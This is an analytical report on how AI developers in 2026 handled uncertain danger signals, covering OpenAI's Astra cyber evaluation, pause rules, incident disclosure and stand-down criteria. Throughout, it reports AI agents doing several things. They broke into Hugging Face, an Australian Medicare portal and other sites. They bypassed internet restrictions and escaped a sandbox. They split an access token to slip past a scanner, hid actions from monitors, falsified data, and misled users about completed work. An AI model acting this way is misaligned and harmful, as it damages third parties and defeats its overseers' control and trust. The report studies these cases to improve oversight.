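The trial neither demonstrates the danger nor rules it out, so the decision depends on the burden of proof. A company that needs proof of danger could cite the trial as grounds for leaving the safeguards out, while one that has to rule the danger out would need to keep them, because its models might still more than double a novice's chances. Keeping them seems right for now, because the filters already exist, the possible loss is enormous, and the upper end of the interval is plausible. But the trial is good evidence against treating a high score on a written test as a measure of what a novice could do.

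### How OpenAI handled Astra

After a few days of alarming test results from Astra, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had no proof that Astra met the definition of Critical, which requires a model either to produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or to devise and carry out entirely new attack strategies from a general goal.

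OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. Work that did meet them continued, and OpenAI monitored every use in which the model could take actions, including training and tests. Each team could resume once it complied, which gave it a reason to improve its security quickly. The company also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The article describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

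OpenAI had also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, but it attributed that separate pause to the Hugging Face break-in. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, restarted the largest on 28 August, and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. The finding that Astra might be Critical stopped less work than that month's events together suggest.

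The later tests were harder to dismiss than the first ones. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that had been made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

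OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to attack that version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

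Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened" systems, OpenAI could have cited these results to say the question was still open. But it relied on its own experts' results and placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

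The release began two days later, with restrictions on the most dangerous uses. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described the first version as limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack with the standard safeguards, and 92 percent with the settings meant for approved defenders. Those defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

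### What the outside testers could not establish

Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra could carry out serious attacks, it had to show that its safeguards were good enough. The safeguards had to stop criminals from using the model and guard against Astra attacking something without being asked.

The evidence on misuse was fairly strong. Four private companies, which had more information about the safeguards than ordinary users have, tried to find phrasings that would unlock the forbidden abilities. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was much less conclusive.

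OpenAI had given the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed a tempting system nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after that system in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a comparable simulation in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people would install. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this explained the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the result is much less worrying.

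Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mostly behaved well. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned about half the time that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", meaning whether it does what its developers and users intend.

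Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, says the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway (Rodriguez, 2026). Apollo's statement was narrower and covered only what its own tests could show about the model's intentions, not the safeguards as a whole. But her complaint has some force, because OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes hide what it was doing from monitors when told to, and the AI Security Institute did not have time to finish testing this in realistic tasks. On 9 September, six days after publishing its safety findings, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

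OpenAI therefore assumed the worst about what Astra could do until tests settled the matter, but it did not wait for independent evidence that settled how Astra would behave. It had reasons not to wait, since its own tests showed improvement over a model already in use, the release was gradual, and monitoring could stop a task that went wrong. More testing might not have helped if Astra had kept noticing the tests. Still, OpenAI had known for four weeks that this might be its most dangerous model yet. Apollo needed a nearly finished version, which may have arrived late, but giving Apollo two weeks instead of three days would have added little time compared with the rest of the delay.

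### Automated research and the sabotage risk reports

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty about AI that does AI research, but handled it differently. Under the policy in force at the start of 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work. A model that crossed this threshold might be able to undermine the company's own work, so Anthropic would have to write a detailed argument identifying the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

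Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, were both below the threshold. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

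Anthropic did not want to rely only on those assessments, so when it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The first report under this promise, on Opus 4.6, appeared on 10 February 2026 and put the risk of sabotage at very low but not negligible. Anthropic had already tried the format on an earlier model, and METR had reviewed that pilot, as it noted in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

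This was a sensible way to handle a dispute that nobody could settle. The report included much of what Anthropic would have had to argue if the model had crossed the threshold, and the company already had the security that the threshold required. A wrong judgment about Opus 4.6 would therefore have had limited consequences. The report also let staff and outsiders discuss the danger directly instead of arguing about whether a survey of 16 colleagues was good enough.

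But the old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was below the threshold, not just to believe it. A small survey of its own employees is weak evidence for that, and a stricter reader would say that Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed. The report also left some doubts about the model's behaviour unresolved. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found nothing egregious in its early tests of Opus 4.6, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

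OpenAI made a similar judgment about Astra, which it placed below the High level for AI that improves AI. One test used 41 real faults from OpenAI's own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, which OpenAI described as below its threshold.

Tests by outsiders do not always help, because the result can depend as much on how the tester scores the model as on what the model does. METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a series of software tasks to measure how long a task it could complete on its own. The answer depended heavily on how METR identified cheating and whether it counted those attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. A threshold based on such a measurement needs a rule for identifying and scoring cheating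 before the test begins, or each side can choose the figure that suits it.

### Do companies act early only when it is cheap?

A sceptic could say that most of these precautions were inexpensive. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to introduce its 2025 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", and warned that this might not be true at higher levels. It had also eased the requirements slightly. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it applied the new security standard to Claude Opus 4, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what the standard had to prevent. It withdrew its firm promise to introduce the later, much more expensive safeguards before any model needed them. On automated research, where finding that a model had crossed the threshold could eventually have been very expensive, it wrote a report but did not say that one had. Rodriguez gives the obvious explanation that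 no company wants to be the first to lose ground to its rivals.

OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence on the other side. When it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its safeguards were not ready, so it delayed the model's release and parts of its development while it built them. This was a real sacrifice, since Astra was to be its flagship product. But the delay lasted only about four weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end it. It also used a single post to announce that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. We don't know what it would have done if the safeguards had needed another six months.

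In late September 2026, OpenAI went further and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done for users. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools that might be unsafe.

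We can learn less from this case about handling unclear evidence than it may appear, because the tests showed fairly clearly that the model behaved worse than its predecessor. A model that misleads its users is also a poor product, and for that reason OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The loss was also moderate, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train other models from the same base. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and thought the company could easily skip a version. Still, the case shows that safety researchers' objections can stop a release at a leading company even when no capability threshold is involved.

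The sceptic's claim is therefore too strong. Companies have acted before their safeguards were finished, and they have given up some revenue to do it. But they have not yet held back a valuable model for many months because of a result that might mean nothing, and the record gives little reason to expect that they would. OpenAI is already rewriting its framework, and it could add the rule it followed with Astra, that safeguards are due whenever it cannot rule a level out. It would give up almost nothing by doing so now, and this good practice would become harder to abandon because any later decision to demand proof of danger first would have to be made in public.

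## Acting on a report or alarm that has not been verified

The people who tested Astra knew what they had tested and could repeat the test. But a company often learns of a possible danger from an unverified report, which is a claim or automatic alert that nobody has checked. The claim might come from a stranger's email, a journalist's question or a worried employee. Whoever receives the report has to decide what to do before knowing whether it is true.

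### From the first report to a decision

The recipient should first write down when the report arrived, who sent it, what the sender observed and, separately, what the sender concluded, so that people who handle the report later can tell how much is known. For example, "An agent contacted an outside server at 02:10" is an observation, while "the model is trying to escape" is an interpretation.

The next step is to grade the report. Intelligence services do this with the Admiralty code, which uses a letter to rate the source's reliability and a number to rate the content's credibility. The code grew out of British naval intelligence work around the Second World War, and NATO adopted it.

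| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: nobody can judge | 6: nobody can judge |

The source and the information are graded separately because a careful engineer can pass on a mistaken rumour and an unreliable source can be right. An anonymous email with a log file that fits what the company knows might be F3. Every new source starts at F, which is not the bottom of the scale, so an F is no reason to ignore a report. People find it hard to keep the two grades separate in practice. A 1968 study for the US Army found that most ratings paired the letter with the matching number, such as B with 2, in which case the second grade adds nothing.

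A low grade still justifies some action, because a step needs less evidence when it would do less harm if the report were false. On an F3 report, a company can preserve its logs, cut a model's internet access or pause one training run, but it should not delete the model or publicly accuse another company.

While those measures are in place, staff look for a second source that does not depend on the first. Two teams reading the same dashboard count as one source, as do ten newspapers quoting the same blog post. The best second source would fail for different reasons than the first, such as the server records of the organisation that the agent supposedly attacked.

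Finally, someone sets a deadline after which a default decision applies if there is still doubt. Without a deadline, staff keep investigating while the activity continues, and the company has in effect decided not to act. Staff can work out the latest sensible deadline by counting back from when the harm could occur, as flood planners do. If an intruder could reach customer data in six hours and cutting off access takes one hour, staff have five hours to decide, or less if nobody knows when the intrusion began.

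### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a default of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and all other use of Astra with tools.

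Someone who wants to stop an expensive training run would normally have to justify it. Under this rule, the run pauses until the person who wants to continue proves that the alert is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 alerts are real and that staff can disprove 76 of the 95 false ones in half an hour. They then pause 24 times, 19 of them unnecessarily. If each pause lasts four hours, OpenAI loses 76 hours of work to those 19 pauses and stops five breaches. That is worthwhile if even one of the five could have become another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

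OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use while running, but it gives no figure for the time lost to pauses.

An AI agent can also do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, so up to an hour may pass before anyone has to stop the activity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took 17,600 actions in four or five days, according to Fortune (2026), or roughly 150 to 180 an hour. OpenAI's eventual goal is for severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

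A real alert tested the rule on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot although it was not supposed to have live internet access. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected the contact about 15 minutes later, and a reviewer began work three minutes after that. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the contact. It continued for more than two and a half hours. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it.

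The alert was correct and the reviewer was quick, but the default failed because nobody was sure who was supposed to carry it out. An automatic stop needs a named person who checks that it happens.

OpenAI also found earlier cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than it should have. In some, the monitoring had treated the agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it had not crossed the boundary. This is weak evidence, because an agent can cross the boundary and still not find what it was looking for.

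By 25 September, OpenAI had also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. One confirmed failure had raised doubts about every run with the same protections, and OpenAI stopped those runs while it checked that it had closed the gap and tested its systems further. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the failure.

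### Early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had warnings well before its models attacked Hugging Face, but they did not reach the people who needed them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and allowed cybersecurity evaluations to resume. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. With a shared record of unverified reports, OpenAI might have connected the two pieces of evidence.

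The agents attacked Hugging Face between about 9 and 13 July. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it had finished its own assessment. It had also gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation runs that day. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

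Hugging Face's notice is a good model for early disclosure. It separated what the company had confirmed (access to some internal datasets and credentials) from what it was still checking (whether customers' or partners' data was affected) and what it had found no evidence of (tampering with public models). Some of its later statements needed correction. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that on 30 July the company revised its account of other organisations' part in the incident. A company that publishes early has to expect corrections, which readers forgive more easily if the first notice said what was uncertain.

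OpenAI responded by first halting frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. Halting broadly first lets a company act before it knows which projects have a problem.

On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported another unverified claim. AI safety experts outside OpenAI thought the models might already have reached a level at which the company's policy required a temporary pause in their development. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that was mainly responsible. This was a sensible way to handle the dispute because OpenAI could make the model safe without first settling what level it had reached.

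OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight, so this case is a weak test of whether they would catch a different kind of attack.

A confirmed incident at one company is also unverified evidence that its competitors' models may have done the same, because the companies train similar models in similar ways. Competitors can check with relatively little effort. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

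### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It first told the Australians on 10 September, in an email to the public tips address of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later. They began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

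OpenAI reported the breach 29 days after recording it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. Waiting was counterproductive because it kept Services Australia, the best independent source, from checking the server records that could have confirmed OpenAI's account.

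A useful warning in August would have needed only the name of the website, the date and a short description of what the agent had done. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

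Services Australia could also have moved faster. The email described misconduct by the sender's own product, and companies seldom invent stories that embarrass them, so B2 would have been a fair grade once the agency had called OpenAI to confirm that it sent the email. That call was necessary because an agency that takes systems offline in response to unconfirmed emails lets anyone shut them down with a fake one. The portal publishes statistics and does not handle patients' records or payments, so switching it off would have inconvenienced some researchers. The agency could have done that on the afternoon of 11 September, when staff first read the email, instead of four days later.

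The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and there was no evidence that anyone's personal information had been exposed. The rating was fair as a measure of damage but a poor guide to who should be told, because this was the first time in Australia that an AI agent had broken into a government system on its own initiative. When a minister's aide asked whether the AI Safety Institute knew, the agency's security chief replied that the agency had initially focused on verification and repair. Like OpenAI, he was following the rule of establishing the facts before telling people.

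### Attempts on a Canadian website

Who was behind an attack is often the hardest part to establish. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found signs of failed attempts to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) counted 899 requests in the records of a Portuguese web archive, 13 of which carried attacks. They wrote that the tactics were consistent with activity they had attributed to OpenAI in the same period, but they did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI".

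That sentence grades two claims separately. Anyone can check the archive's records, so the claim that someone tried to break in is at least a 2 on the Admiralty scale. The claim that it was OpenAI is closer to a 3, because another company's agents could have behaved the same way. Headlines tend to merge such claims, so doubts about the culprit can make people doubt the attack.

The Canadian government could search its own systems without knowing who was responsible. Transluce notified it of the findings on 28 September, two days before publishing them. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that Canada's cybersecurity centre replied on 29 September that it had no indication of a compromise. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. OpenAI's logs are the obvious second source, since they do not depend on the Portuguese archive.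 But OpenAI controls those logs and has an interest in the answer, so an outsider should be able to check its search.

The table gives the dates for the four cases.

| Case | First sign | Confirmation | First protective step | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Late May at OpenAI; week of 13 July at Hugging Face | 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | Week of 13 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
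| Medicare portal | By 12 August, in OpenAI's review | 15 September | 15 September, portal offline | 10 September to the agency; 24 September to the public |
| Training run | 20 September, about 15 minutes after the contact | By 25 September, in OpenAI's report | 20 September, run stopped after more than two and a half hours | By 25 September |
| Canadian archive | 28 May and 9 June, in archived records | None for the culprit | Checks by Canada, by 29 September | 28 September to Canada; 30 September to the public |

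### Legal deadlines and the certainty they require

A reporting law has to specify how sure a company must be before the clock starts, as well as how long it then has.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Learning of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
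| EU code of practice | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

New York's wording suits unverified reports best. A company in California can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is over, and it controls how long that takes. Under New York's reasonable-belief standard, the deadline can arrive before the investigation ends.

The EU code also makes early reporting easier because the first report is not expected to be complete. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a first report, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. A company can therefore report on time without guessing at what it has not yet confirmed.

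OpenAI's 29-day wait over Medicare was longer than any of the standard deadlines, but this does not mean it broke a law. SB 53 mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. All three rules also require reports to go to a public authority in the jurisdiction that made the rule, so following them would not necessarily have alerted Services Australia. A duty to tell the affected organisation would do more to limit the damage.

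Companies may also disagree with regulators about what counts as an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, using an established procedure, but saw another episode as more like a research finding. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The article points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

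OpenAI has since set its own targets for publishing incidents. An Australian official's email quoted a news report that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. These are useful defaults, but a company can postpone publication by deciding that an investigation is not minor. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome.

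### Reports from employees

Employees often see the first signs of a problem, as the team at OpenAI did in May. Their reports are usually unverified because the person who notices something odd may not have access to the records that would explain it.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has a separate category for AI safety, with examples such as breaches of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in testing. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, subject experts and senior leaders review these reports, and the board's safety committee may also review them. The policy does not specify whether the experts come from outside the company. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It also checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case.

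Those times suit a complaint about how managers run a testing programme, but they are far too slow for an employee who suspects that an agent is breaking out of its test environment. An automatic alert about the same thing would require a decision within half an hour, so the employee's report should go straight to the people on call and have the same deadline. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few restart one, because an unnecessary stop wastes hours, while an unwise restart could do much more harm.

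Anthropic already took anonymous reports, and an update it published in March 2026 added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations of its policy. The informal inquiries may turn out to be the more valuable addition, because an employee who has seen one puzzling log entry may not be willing to accuse a colleague but may well ask a question.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose reports turn out to be wrong. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If the law protected only correct reports, employees would wait for proof, and their warnings would come too late. Covered staff can report to the authorities or to a manager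 with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the reporter monthly updates on the investigation.

This part of the law may not protect an engineer whose job doesn't involve safety incidents, even though that engineer could easily be the first to notice a problem. Reporting to a newspaper is riskier still, because OpenAI lists leaks to the media as a form of misconduct.

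### False warnings of nuclear attack

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both prepared to launch on warning, which means firing their missiles on the evidence of satellites and radar, before the enemy's had landed. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so leaders might have had only a few minutes to decide. They could not have recalled a nuclear missile launched by mistake, whereas a company that pauses a training run by mistake can restart it the next day.

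On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

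On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, displays at different command centres disagreed, and the sensors had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip had been replacing zeros with twos.

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system showed one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later admitted that he had not been certain. He did not trust the new system, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar found nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

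On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Before operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, the alarm had reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase had been activated for the first time in such an alert. Some analysts doubt that Russia came close to launching missiles.

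Officers kept these alarms from becoming disasters by checking one source against another and by starting from the belief that an attack was unlikely. To illustrate how much each contributes, suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

| Situation | Probability of a real attack |
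|---|---|
| One system raises an alarm | About 0.1% |
| A second, independent system agrees | About 50% |
| The second system sees nothing | About 0.001% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the chance beforehand is one in a thousand | About 50% |

In a crisis, a single alarm is as convincing as two independent alarms in peacetime. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when US-Soviet relations were very tense. A more frightened officer might have believed the satellite warning.

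The second source used to check a report may also fail. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes an alarm on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape was running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the other radars that should have checked the report were not working. The operators learned that the report was false when there was no explosion. Sagan argues that adding safeguards makes a system more complicated and can create new ways for it to fail. For instance, material meant to train people to handle alarms caused the 1979 alarm.

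Even the preparations were risky. Starting a bomber's engines takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but the other side might see it and conclude that an attack is coming. Anyone deciding whether a step is reversible therefore has to consider how others will react to it.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models false alarms as random events and estimates the chance that leaders would mistake one for an attack and launch nuclear weapons in response. That chance is higher during a crisis. Even a small risk from each alarm adds up over time. For example, if there were one serious false alarm a year, and each had a one in a thousand chance of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one launch in 50 years would be about 5 percent.

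Launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack is the extreme case of an irreversible response to an unverified signal. If the alarm is false, the launch starts a nuclear war. If it is true, the launch mainly saves the country's own land-based missiles from destruction. It does not stop the missiles already in the air, and a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after the attack. By the cost-loss rule, launching would require near certainty, which no warning system can provide in a few minutes.

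People who can't resolve a doubt before time runs out should choose the option they can still reverse. Nuclear forces should therefore hold fire by default, whereas OpenAI's responders are supposed to intervene.

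## Dealing with false, premature and missed alarms

A company that stops work whenever it cannot disprove an alert will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong. Suppose its framework has six triggers, it checks each one four times a year, and every check independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm across the year's 24 checks is then 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 percent.

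A rate of 1 percent per check would reduce that to 21 percent, but the same tests would then miss more real dangers. Real checks are also not fully independent. If a model has memorised a set of biology questions, several of its biology scores may rise together, so false alarms come less often but in clusters.

From the start, a framework needs a rule for when to end a halt. Otherwise the company will have to write one during its first halt, when every day of delay costs money.

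### Writing a stand-down rule

A company can have two good reasons to lift its measures: it has found that the alarm was false, which requires evidence about the model, or it has dealt with a real danger, which requires evidence about the safeguards. The rule should require the company to state which reason applies. Otherwise it can justify lifting the measures by combining a slightly reassuring test with a half-finished safeguard, when neither is enough alone.

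A model does not lose abilities during a pause, so the passage of time is not a reason to call off an alarm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats every test result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do. If a model gets one high score and one low score, staff still have to explain the high one, for instance by showing that the test questions had leaked into the training data and that the model does badly on new questions.

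In the invented example with a 5 percent action threshold, a positive result put the probability of danger at 33 percent. A negative result from an equally good, independent test lowered it to 5.9 percent, which is still above the threshold. A second negative result would lower it to 0.8 percent, so that developer's rule should require two negative results.

The score for standing down should also be lower than the score that sets off the alarm. Suppose the alarm fires at 50 and a model's score typically varies by 3 points from one test to the next. If the model's true level is exactly 50, each test is as likely to score above 50 as below it, and over eight tests the company would switch its safeguards on or off three or four times. If it lifts them only when the score falls below 44, each test has about a 2 percent chance of lifting them by mistake. Thermostats use the same kind of gap to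 keep the heating from constantly switching on and off. The drawback is that false alarms last longer. A model with a true level of 46 that set off the alarm by chance would need four more tests on average before the safeguards were lifted.

The person who decides when to lift the measures should not run the delayed project or be responsible for its revenue. Each measure also needs a review date, when someone must renew or lift it and give reasons. Without that date, measures that cause little disruption tend to stay because nobody gains by questioning them, while everyone delayed by the more disruptive measures pushes to have them lifted.

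For a cybersecurity trigger, the complete rule might keep the safeguards in place until the model scores below the stand-down level on two independent tests with current tools and staff have explained the original result. The head of security and an outside reviewer would both have to agree to lift the safeguards. Within 30 days, the company would publish the evidence, the cost of the halt and any objections from staff. Publication makes it harder to lift a measure for a bad reason and lets other developers learn which of their own tests give false alarms.

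### How OpenAI has lifted its pauses

OpenAI lifted at least three pauses in 2026, each time because it had improved its safeguards, not because it had found the alarm to be false.

| What OpenAI paused | Evidence for restarting | What it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model (before July) | Replays of earlier failures with new monitoring | Limited, monitored access |
| Some training of its latest models (August) | New isolation and monitoring, then smaller training runs | The largest run on 28 August, with some small runs still on hold |
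| Training of its most capable models (September) | Attempts by its own agents to break out | Training on 1 October |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case. The model got round its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted results on a public website despite instructions to post them only to Slack. In another task, it split an access token in two so that a security scanner would not detect it. OpenAI paused access, built monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions, and replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

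That was reasonable evidence for restoring limited access, though OpenAI noted that a model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay. A replay also tests only for failures the company already knows about. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the day its staff linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its more secure systems before other work. This is a good order for lifting a halt, since that research may help with the danger that caused the halt. When OpenAI announced the restart of its largest run, it did not give the results the run had to achieve or name the person who approved it.

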